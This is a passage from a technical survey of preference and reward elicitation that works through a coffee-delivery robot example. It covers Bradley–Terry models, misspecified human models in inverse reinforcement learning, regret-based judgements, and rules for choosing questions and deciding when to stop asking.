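A smaller β flattens the posterior because an unreliable owner could easily have picked B by mistake. A larger β brings the robot close to ruling out θ = 0.25, which it would do completely if the owner never erred.

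If she then picks B over C, the robot repeats the calculation from its new probabilities. With β = 1, the posterior becomes 0.29, 0.48 and 0.24, and θ = 1 is now the most likely value. This method assumes that her errors are independent. If she has confused the names of two routes, she will make the same mistake each time, and the robot will become more confident in a wrong estimate.

### A posterior or a single best estimate

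A robot can use maximum likelihood, which fits the single value of θ that makes the answers most likely, instead of keeping a posterior. After the first answer, the best-fitting of the three values is θ = 3, so the robot takes route C. If it instead averages over the posterior for β = 1, the utilities are −7.43 for A, −4.81 for B and −5 for C, so it takes B. The single estimate leaves out the better-than-even chance that θ is lower, in which case C is an unnecessary detour.

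If θ could be any number, the best fit to the first answer would be infinite, because a higher θ always makes choosing B over A more likely. The second answer brings the best fit down to about 1.3. Single estimates therefore become reasonable as answers accumulate, but they don't include a measure of their uncertainty, which a robot needs to judge whether another question is worth asking.

Large systems usually compute a single estimate because tracking the probability of every possible setting of a large neural network is impractical. The Elo system used in chess is a simple version of this method. It raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is more surprising. The Stanford textbook shows that these steps gradually fit a Bradley–Terry model.

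### What the answers cannot settle

The owner's answers depend only on the differences in utility between routes, so adding the same amount to every route's utility doesn't change them. The robot therefore can't learn from the owner's comparisons between routes whether a coffee is worth 7 to the owner or nothing. To find out whether to deliver the coffee at all, the robot has to include staying put among the options.

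The answers also don't determine the scale of utility, because they depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The coffee formula fixes the scale by measuring utility in metres, but one question still can't separate θ from β. An owner who picks B over A 73% of the time could have θ = 1 and β = 1, or θ = 3 and β = 0.2. Asking the owner to choose between B and C would separate these two cases, which repeating the first question can't do, because the owner would pick B 73% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second.

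A person's mistakes also reveal how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Someone who compares outcomes without error always ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. To tell these cases apart, the robot must ask her about the gamble itself or observe how often she gets the comparisons wrong.

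Large gaps are slow to measure this way because the owner rarely picks the worse option. With β = 1, that happens about once in 150 times when the gap is 5, and once in 22,000 when it is 10. A few choices show the order but not the size of the gap. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes judging a learned reward by how well it predicts which option wins. The paper also questions whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering if comparisons are the only access to it. The coffee robot needs numerical rewards, not just an ordering, to weigh a better route against a small chance of a spill.

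Pooling different people's answers adds another ambiguity. If half of all owners rank the routes A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone answered at random. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise answers can't identify the types of people who gave them, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

### When the response model is wrong

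With enough answers, random mistakes average out, but a wrong model of how people answer still gives a wrong estimate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley–Terry model recovers when its assumptions are false. The model fits exactly only if each option has a positive score and the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their scores. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the snack experiment, the odds were 5.25 to 1 for KitKat over M&M's and 1.38 to 1 for M&M's over Fruit Snacks, so the odds for KitKat over Fruit Snacks should have been 7.25 to 1, but they were 1.56 to 1.

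When no set of scores fits every comparison, maximum likelihood finds the scores that fit best overall, giving more weight to the pairs that people compared more often. The choice of questions can then change the result even with unlimited answers. A researcher who never asks people to choose between KitKat and Fruit Snacks would get a model that fits the data perfectly but predicts that 88% of people prefer KitKat, when only 61% do. One who never asks people to choose between KitKat and M&M's would also get a perfect fit, but the model would predict 53% for KitKat, when the real figure is 84%.

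A good fit can also come from the way a dataset was made. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits automatically if the winning and losing replies come independently from separate "good" and "bad" sources. The scores then reflect how much more often each reply comes from the good source than from the bad one. Such a fit doesn't show that anyone compared the replies and preferred one.

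Robots that learn by watching people act also need a model of how a person plans. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when that model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings.

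The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an error in β is harmless in this setting because the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward. The coffee formula shows why the learner needs that freedom when the owner has θ = 3 and β = 0.2 but the robot assumes β = 1. If the weights on length and exposure are both free, the robot fits 0.2 and 0.6, which have the correct ratio of 3. If the weight on length is fixed at 1, the best-fitting weight on exposure is about 1.3, given equal numbers of answers about the two pairs, and the robot takes route B instead of C.

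An error in the discount factor can do far more damage. Suppose a reward function adds 900 points for entering a side room, subtracts 100 for each further second inside and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. For someone who discounts by 0.9 per second, these amounts cancel exactly, however long the visit, so they don't affect her behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore can't rule them out. But if her true discount factor is 0.89, entering the room and leaving a second later is worth 10 points. A robot that used the inferred reward with that discount factor would take a long detour to visit the room.

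With larger amounts, an even smaller error has the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. They prove the same for errors about how actions change the world.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find a bad worst case but are more optimistic about ordinary ones. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but deviates sharply at the actions in the dataset, so the inferred reward can be badly wrong. They consider such a person unlikely, and prove a more reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action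 more likely again. The average squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the error in the model of the person, where *c* measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to those parameters.

This bound can be loose. In the choice between A and B, an owner with θ = 3 picks B almost every time, and a slightly different θ would hardly change that. If θ can be as high as 3, *c* is at most 0.027, so the bound allows a squared error 75 times the error in the model.

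Hong and colleagues tested the more hopeful result in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, misunderstood the controls or were still learning. The researchers also trained a program to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to this imitation, the error in the estimated reward fell, with no sign of a sudden failure.

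Each of these tests involved inferring only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for a reward with hidden terms that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that the positive theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and measures error in a way that can miss a reversed ranking. The two sets of results are compatible. A robot whose reward has a few well-chosen weights is closer to the cases that Hong and colleagues tested, while a neural network that can assign any reward to any situation is more likely to fail in the ways Skalse and Abate describe. They suggest restricting the set of possible rewards as a partial remedy, but the set must still include the true reward.

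Designers may not need a perfect model of the person. In simulations described in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational gave much worse estimates than modeling the person as short-sighted, even when the details of the short-sightedness were wrong. The same answers may not be enough to determine both the reward and the response model. A person who always picks B over A may prefer B, or may prefer A and always choose the worse option. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

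### What people judge in a short clip

When people compare short clips of behaviour, the Bradley–Terry model needs a number for each clip, and researchers disagree about which number people have in mind. Most assume it is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues argue for *regret*, used here for the reward a clip's moves give up compared with the best possible moves. When actions have predictable results,

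regret = V(start) − (reward within the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the robot can still collect from a given position.

Suppose the owner has θ = 1, so the best route from the starting point is B, worth −4. In one clip, the robot rolls 1 m into an empty alcove and will have to come back out. In the other, it covers the first metre of route B, which includes the 1 s near the laptop.

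| Clip | Reward within the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the alcove | −1 | −4 | −5 | 2 |
| Past the laptop | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

With β = 1, an owner who judges by partial return picks the alcove clip 73% of the time. An owner who judges by regret picks the laptop clip 88% of the time, because that clip shows progress.

The mismatch affects what the robot learns. If the owner picks the laptop clip and the robot assumes partial return, it takes her answer as evidence that she doesn't mind the laptop. Starting from equal probabilities, it gives 58% to θ = 0.25 and 6% to θ = 3. If it assumes regret, the probabilities stay near a third each (34%, 36% and 30%). This is sensible because entering the alcove is a waste whatever she thinks of the laptop.

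The models also differ when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning rates well under partial return. Regret in its general form depends on the decision's expected result, so a bad bet is a mistake even if it pays off.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on partial return can't guarantee this, partly because they stay the same when a constant is added to the reward for every step. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points per step gives all clips of the same length the same bonus, so comparisons between them don't change. But the robot now gains 1 point per step and scores highest by never reaching the goal. Forcing every task to last a fixed time removes this problem, and Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers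 do so partly for this reason.

The proof about regret depends on people being able to recognise good moves. A learner that uses regret also has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward function, which takes much more computation than adding up rewards.

### Human answers in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Moving cost money, coins earned a little, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Because the volunteers had been taught these rewards, the researchers had a known answer to check against. Each volunteer then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed "can't tell" answers and people who seemed not to understand the game, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

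Regret predicted these answers better than partial return did. Its average prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to people's actual answers was about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return, so both left much unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

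The researchers also used the answers to train delivery policies. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though regret usually did slightly better. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the clips to help it. Without those clips, it produced policies that did worse than random moves. The game is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but weaker evidence that they can judge regret in a task where the best move is hard to see.

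### Getting people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. They used the delivery game again and compared each change with a control group. One group saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it. This can't work outside an experiment, since a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward. Other groups learned to calculate one of the numbers. The remaining groups had no special training and answered a differently worded question.

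The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage answers based on regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | People per group | Answers closer to partial return | Answers closer to regret | Effect on learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
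| Show the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes | Better for both |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change | Better for both |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change | Better for both |

The judgements about learned rewards come from comparing performance curves by eye, without a significance test. With nine or ten people per group, a couple of unusual volunteers could also affect the results.

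Volunteers who learned to calculate regret and then switched games reported more trouble concentrating, which may explain why their answers didn't change. They also had less room to improve. Even untrained people's answers in that experiment fitted the regret model more closely than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model, which supports the earlier finding that regret comes more naturally.

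Rewording a question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to take into account where the van ended up, including any luck in the tunnels. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores that luck.

### Better measurement or undue steering

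Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express their underlying rewards, not the rewards themselves. That description is fair when the change makes a question clearer. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether to judge the clip itself or where it leads, and people may interpret it differently without the robot detecting the difference. Survey designers routinely remove such ambiguities. But neutral wording doesn't guarantee that answers are free of influence. The researchers cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system.

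Training people to follow a formula is riskier. Suppose a designer teaches the coffee owner to add up metres and seconds near the laptop before each answer. Her answers will fit the coffee formula closely, but she may stop considering that route A blocks the printer. The better fit would then conceal a missing feature. In a related case, volunteers who learned to calculate partial return gave answers that matched the assumed model more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to identify the reward, which remains a problem even when the answers fit the model better.

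So a good fit to the assumed model doesn't show that an instruction helped. In the delivery game, the researchers could compare each learned reward with the one they had taught. Designers who don't know the true reward could keep one group on neutral wording and ask its members to choose between routes shown in full. If the reward learned from instructed answers predicts those choices better than the reward learned from neutral answers, the instruction has probably improved the measurement. If it predicts them worse, people have learned to answer as the model assumes instead of expressing what they want.

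Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people separately about outcomes and decisions, and interpreting each set of answers with the response model that matches the question. Designers then may not have to choose one model for everyone. A person could report both that winning the lottery is better than losing and that buying the ticket was a mistake.

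## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

The coffee robot can ask its owner to choose between A and B, A and C, or B and C. The usual way to pick a question is to work out what the robot would believe after each possible answer (the Bradley–Terry update) and score the question by the average improvement. Researchers differ over what counts as an improvement, so the table scores the questions under four rules, with θ equally likely to be 0.25, 1 or 3 and β = 1. The last row checks the rules on a question that can't teach the robot anything, a choice between two identical copies of route A.

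| Question | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal | Value of information | Worst-case regret left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | **0.50** | 0.498 | **0.110** | 1 |
| A or B | 0.26 | 0.419 | 0.003 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.20 | 0.472 | 0.068 | **0.5** |
| A or A | 0 | **0.500** | 0 | 1 |

Higher is better in every column except the last, which also assumes that the owner never answers wrongly.

### Learning about the owner or improving the delivery

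*Information gain* measures how much an answer is expected to tell the robot about θ:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer given θ).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) interprets the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second as the person's own uncertainty when she answers. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

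If the robot asks the owner to choose between A and C, it expects the owner to pick C 53% of the time, so the first term is 0.997 bits. An owner with θ = 3 almost always picks C, one with θ = 0.25 picks A 90% of the time, and one with θ = 1 is equally likely to pick either. The entropy of their answers averages 0.493 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.50 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify θ.

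The *expected value of information* measures how much better the robot's choice will be after the answer. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as

value = Σ P(answer) × (best average utility after that answer) − (best average utility now).

If the robot doesn't ask, it takes route B. If it asks and the owner picks C over A, the robot switches to C, which is then 0.21 better than B on average. If she picks A, the robot still takes B. The probability that she picks C is 0.53, so the question is worth 0.53 × 0.21, or 0.11.

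The order of the other two questions depends on which of these rules is used. "A or B?" is more informative about θ than "B or C?", mainly because an owner with θ = 3 almost never picks A. But an answer of B to "A or B?" leaves the robot's choice unchanged, and an answer of A moves it to a route that is only 0.01 better on average. An answer of C to "B or C?" moves it to a route that is 0.18 better.

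For one delivery, the value of information is the right measure. Information gain makes more sense when the robot will use θ for many decisions it can't yet list, such as deliveries in other offices. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) calls this pure preference elicitation, because it ignores how good the items in the question are. A gain of 0.003 m is trivial for one delivery but adds up to about 3 m over 1,000 deliveries by the same three routes.

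Both rules rely on the starting probabilities and the response model being accurate. If β were 0.2, the question "A or C?" would give only 0.08 bits and have no value for the delivery, since neither answer should change the robot's choice of B. A robot that wrongly assumed β = 1 would ask anyway and switch to C on weak evidence.

### Volume removal

Each answer makes some values of θ less credible. *Volume removal* picks the question expected to strike out the most probability, before the robot rescales what remains. Its score is

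1 − Σ P(answer)²,

where P(answer) is the chance of each answer, averaged over the robot's current beliefs. The score is highest when all answers are equally likely.

This would be sensible if people never made mistakes and no options tied, because an even split would then also give the most information. But when people make mistakes, an answer can be unpredictable because the options are identical. In the table, a choice between two copies of route A scores higher than any real question, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always get the maximum score. They suggest the rule has worked in practice only because the software that searches for questions tends to settle on a more useful one.

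Nearly identical options cause the same problem. Suppose a robot knows only that its owner wants it to reach for a plate at some speed between 0 and 10 m/s. Volume removal would have it ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, a difference she can't see. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) reports this problem with similar trajectories. Information gain avoids it by subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer, and takes about as much computation as volume removal. In simulations of four control tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain learned the reward weights faster than volume removal.

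### Cutting down the possible weights

Polyhedral methods keep the set of all weights that agree with the answers so far, without assigning probabilities to them. When utility is linear, this set is a polyhedron. Each comparison cuts the set with a plane, and the answer determines which side to keep.

With one unknown weight, the polyhedron is an interval. Suppose θ is between 0 and 4. Asking the owner to choose between B and C cuts the interval at 2, where the two routes are equally good. If she picks B, θ is between 0 and 2, and asking about A and C cuts that interval at 1. If she then picks A, θ is between 0 and 1, and asking about A and B cuts at 0.5. The three answers reduce the interval's length from 4 to 0.5.

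Good cuts are harder to choose when there are many weights. The classic method, by the marketing researcher Olivier Toubia and co-authors, looks for two products whose dividing plane passes near the centre of the polyhedron, roughly at right angles to its longest axis. Successive planes can still be nearly parallel, which leaves a long, thin set. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) choose the cuts first and then look for products to match. They find the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and choose a round of perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre, one for each unknown weight. They then solve linear equations to find pairs of products that produce those cuts.

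The new method provably shrinks the width of the set by at least a constant factor every round, a guarantee the classic method lacks. In experiments with linear utilities, the two methods converged at comparable rates, so the new one offers more certainty about the result but does not clearly reduce the number of questions.

The proof assumes that the person never answers wrongly and that the interviewer never misrecords an answer. That assumption is hard to defend, and a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true value. An owner with θ = 0.25 and β = 1 mistakenly picks C over B 15% of the time. If she does, the robot keeps only values above 2 and chooses route C for her, at a regret of 2.25, whatever she says later. She has only a 48% chance of answering all three questions above correctly. Cutting near the centre also makes mistakes more likely as the set shrinks, because later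 questions compare options of nearly equal utility. Wei and colleagues describe the Bayesian approach as the complement that handles errors, and mention an older polyhedral design that allows for a limited number of inconsistent answers.

### Regret without a prior

A designer may have no basis for saying how likely each θ is. *Minimax regret* then chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The maximum regret of an option x is

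MR(x) = max over θ and over every option y of (utility of y − utility of x).

The maximum regret is 6 for route A, because an owner with θ = 3 would lose that much compared with C. It is 2.25 for C and 1 for B, so the robot takes B.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) chooses a question by comparing the current choice with the alternative that would give it the most regret. For route B, that alternative is C, when θ is 3. Assuming the owner answers correctly, if she picks C over B, θ must be 3 and no regret remains. If she picks B, θ is 0.25 or 1, and the regret of taking B is at most 0.5. Either of the other questions could leave a worst-case regret of 1. The best question under this rule is therefore B against C, which has the lowest information gain of the three.

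The robot can also apply the idea when it has probabilities. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) replaces the worst case with an average, the expected loss from recommending one option instead of another. The expected loss from recommending B is 0.33 against C and 0.17 against A, so the robot would again ask about B and C.

Minimax regret is only as sensible as the list of possible preferences it is applied to. If the designer added θ = 10, the maximum regret of route B would rise to 8 while that of C stayed at 2.25, and the robot would switch to C, even if only one owner in a million had a θ of 10. *UCP-Networks* (2013) defends the rule as reasonable when nothing is known about how preferences are distributed, which is a good guide to when to use it.

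The calculation can also be slow for long sequences of actions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tests a rule that takes less computation, which is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values. This rule can choose a question without calculating the regret, but it needs more questions to reduce the regret.

### Looking only one question ahead

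The best sequence of questions is usually too hard to compute, so all these rules choose one question at a time. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that this can miss a pair of questions that are valuable only if both are asked.

On the coffee routes, a robot that looks only one step ahead would never ask the first question if β is 0.9. After asking "A or B?" once, it would take route B whatever the owner answered, so the value of asking is exactly 0. Asking twice is worth 0.10 if her errors are independent, because two answers of A would move the robot to route A and two answers of B would move it to route C.

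Information gain is less prone to this, because a question can be informative without changing the decision. Bıyık and colleagues at first claimed that choosing the most informative question each time produces a sequence provably close to the best possible one. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) acknowledges that this guarantee does not hold when the robot adapts its questions to the answers.

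### When another answer isn't worth it

The oldest stopping rules use the same measures. A robot using minimax regret can stop when the worst-case regret falls below a tolerance. If the owner accepts a regret of 0.5, one error-free answer to B or C is always enough. *RIGA* (2023) uses this rule and combines regret-based questions with a genetic search for good solutions. *UCP-Networks* adds a second rule, which is to stop when no question would improve the decision enough to justify the effort of asking it.

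The value of information measures a question's benefit in the same units as the annoyance of answering it. If each question bothers the owner as much as 5 cm of extra route, "A or C?" and "B or C?" are worth asking, but "A or B?" isn't. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract the annoyance from the information gain and stop when the result isn't positive for any question. A designer then has to decide how much annoyance a bit is worth, and no fixed rate works for the coffee routes, because "A or B?" provides more bits than "B or C?" but improves the delivery only about a twentieth as much.

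Bıyık and colleagues also prove that their rule stops at the best moment. The proof relies on later questions being worth no more than the best current question. This is true on average for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when the robot picks its next question after hearing an answer. For example, learning which language the owner reads may be worth little by itself but make the next question much more informative.

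### ALEC

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents ALEC, a method for finding the best of *n* options without trying to score all of them accurately. Its stopping point depends on the risk of choosing the wrong option. The user gives ratios, such as "water is twice as good as coffee", instead of plain choices. The first *n* comparisons link all the options together, and ALEC fits a priority to each option by least squares on the logarithms of the ratios. The user then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked option she hasn't yet compared with it directly. ALEC refits the priorities after each answer, which can change the leader.

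The user sets a tolerance ε. At 5%, she is content with an option whose priority is up to 5% below that of the best. For each rival, ALEC calculates the probability that the rival beats the leader by more than this, and adds the probabilities up:

bound = Σ F( −(lead + δ) / (s√R) ), with δ = −ln(1 − ε).

Here *lead* is the leader's estimated advantage over that rival on the logarithmic scale, and *s* is the typical size of an error. ALEC estimates *s* from a starting guess and from how much the answers disagree. *R* measures how indirectly the answers connect the two options. It is 1 if a single judgement links them and 4 if only a chain of four does, and it falls as more chains connect them. *F* is the cumulative *t* distribution, which resembles the normal curve but assigns more probability to large errors. Adding the probabilities can only overstate the total risk, so if the error model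 is right, ALEC errs towards asking too many questions.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate this with seven drinks. Six starting judgements put water first, ahead of coffee by 2 to 1 and of milk by 4 to 1. Milk still adds as much to the bound as coffee, about 7 percentage points each, because water's larger lead over milk rests on a chain of four judgements. With no tolerance, the bound starts at 35%. It falls to 14% after the user compares water with tea, then to 5% after she compares water with beer. A user who accepts a 10% risk can therefore stop after 8 of the 21 possible judgements.

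ALEC was tested on simulated users with 11 or 15 options and three levels of error, with 1,000 runs of each combination. The tolerance was 5% and the accepted risk 10%, with a cap of 2*n* questions beyond the starting set. ALEC used 11–36% fewer questions than the cap allowed, or 8–24% fewer counting the starting comparisons. With 15 options, it used 35 to 42 judgements on average, while comparing every pair would take 105.

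Those savings are relative to the cap and to complete questioning, and the advantage over better alternatives is small. With the same stopping rule, an improved version of a method from the 1980s asked slightly fewer questions than ALEC but found the best option less often, by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also compared the stopping rule with giving every simulated user a fixed number of ALEC questions, at least as many as the rule used on average. The rule identified the best option significantly more often in only one of six settings. Its main benefit is showing which users' answers have met the target, which happened in only 28–70% of runs. The rest ended at the cap.

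Among the runs that met the target, at most 9.5% chose an option more than 5% worse than the best, just within the promised limit of 10%. In the setting with the most errors, though, the uncertainty range for this rate extends to 13.5%. In that setting, the rate rose to between 17% and 18% when ALEC started from a more optimistic guess about the size of errors.

The simulated answers contained the same kind of independent errors that the formula assumes, except in a few checks such as rounding the answers to a nine-point scale. The results are therefore good evidence that the bound works when its error model is roughly right. They can't show how well the bound works when people tire or repeat a mistake, or whether giving ratios takes people more effort than they save by answering fewer questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step is an experiment with human users.

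### When moral preferences shift

According to slides for the Stanford textbook, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the cost of annotation. Such savings depend on people's preferences being stable and fitting the model. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) doubt that moral preferences meet these conditions. They cite a study in which people made 60 choices between kidney patients on each of ten days. Many participants weighted the patients' features differently from one day to the next. On some repeated questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the same person's usual answer.

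Keswani and colleagues simulated people with such problems and compared two methods of choosing questions against random selection. One was a Bayesian method that chose questions by information gain. The other asked about the pair closest to the current boundary between predicted answers. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers tested the fitted weights on 1,000 new comparisons.

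In one set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through, for example by starting to judge patients on a single feature. With five features and a change after ten answers, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within ten more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the interview. Their early questions had been chosen to suit preferences the person no longer held. The researchers suggest that discounting old answers might help, but a designer would first have to suspect that preferences had changed.

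The methods all modeled preferences as a weighted sum of features, and they could also lose their advantage when that model was wrong. When the simulated people instead followed if-then rules or used several features that the system couldn't see, the methods' questions were about as good as random ones. Their questions still helped when there were a few interactions between features.

The effect of inconsistent answers depended on their cause. If people had fixed weights and made more mistakes on close calls, the Bayesian method stayed ahead even when mistakes were frequent. If they drew slightly different weights for every question, like the coffee owner who accepts a whole range of θ, neither method beat random selection at almost any level of variation.

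No real people took part, and the simulated changes were stylised, so these results don't show how often choosing questions fails in practice. But they give designers a reason to include some random questions in every interview, because the answers to those questions test the model fairly and remain useful if the model is wrong.

### Informative questions that are nearly tied

Two options can tie because they are practically the same or because large differences between them cancel out. The question is useless only in the first case. The Stanford textbook measures how much one answer reveals about a weight near its current estimate by p(1 − p)x², where p is the chance of picking one of the options and x is the difference between them on the feature with that weight (taking β as 1). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie. At θ = 1, A and C are exactly tied but differ by 3 s of exposure, so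 comparing them gives 2.25. Comparing A with B gives 0.79, and comparing B with C gives 0.20. Comparing two copies of route A gives 0 because x = 0.

So a rule that avoids near-identical options can still lead the robot to ask about large trade-offs that the person can't settle. The owner with θ = 1 has no reason to prefer A or C, so she answers at random, yet the robot treats her answer as evidence. Half the time she says C, the robot takes C, and she loses 1. If it hadn't asked, it would have taken B, the best route for her. The owner with θ = 0.25 also does slightly worse on average, because she sometimes picks C by mistake. Only the owner with θ = 3 benefits from the best question in the table.

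Bıyık and colleagues propose adding an "About Equal" button as a remedy. In their response model, people are likely to press it when the gap in utility is small. With their simulation setting, adding the button to the question "A or C?" raises the information gain from 0.50 to 0.70 bits and the value for the delivery from 0.11 to 0.26. Most of the improvement comes from the owner with θ = 0.25. When she picks A, her answer is now reliable enough for the robot to take A.

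These gains depend on people pressing the button only because the options are close. People in the kidney study seemed to flip a coin for other reasons too, and a robot that treated such answers as ties would learn the wrong weights. Another remedy is to penalise hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the rest, so that the person has less to weigh. Each question may reveal less, but the robot relies less on its guess about how she handles a difficult choice.

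## Eliciting preferences over robot behaviour

So far the coffee robot has had three routes to offer. A robot arm carrying a mug can follow infinitely many paths, so it has to generate motions before it can ask about them, and showing them to someone takes time. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people rank three ways for an arm to hand them an object. Each motion lasted nine seconds, so watching the options for one question took almost half a minute. Some motions, such as waving a knife near a person, are also too dangerous to perform.

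### The usual loop

Robots follow the same steps as other elicitation systems, usually modelling preferences as a weighted sum of features such as a mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop. They also have to generate the pairs of motions they ask about, and after the final weight update, a planner has to find the best motion for whatever room the robot is in.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed an early version of this loop for driving. Their software generated each question by searching for the two physically feasible drives that scored highest on volume removal. It converged on the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new drives for them. Bıyık and colleagues then replaced volume removal with information gain. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based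 Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process to model preferences that a weighted sum doesn't fit well.

Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so learning many reward weights from comparisons alone is slow. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts with demonstrations, which give the robot a rough estimate of the weights, and uses comparisons to refine it. This works well if the estimate is uncertain where the demonstrations were poor, but badly if it is confident and wrong.

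### What the demonstrations left unclear

Suppose the coffee's owner guides the arm through three deliveries. The paths are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 m long, but the arm spends 0, 2 and 4 s near the laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to think about it. A standard learner assumes that she doesn't care.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat a wide spread as a reason to ask. They simulate demonstrators who care about a feature and others who ignore it, to learn how much spread to expect in each case. A language model removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple, since these vary widely too. The robot then names the unclear feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests more demonstrations.

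Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, giving three demonstrations per request. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test motions. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it performed its current best attempt before asking. These changes are small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. But the results suggest that asking for more demonstrations doesn't help much if people don't know what was wrong with the first ones.

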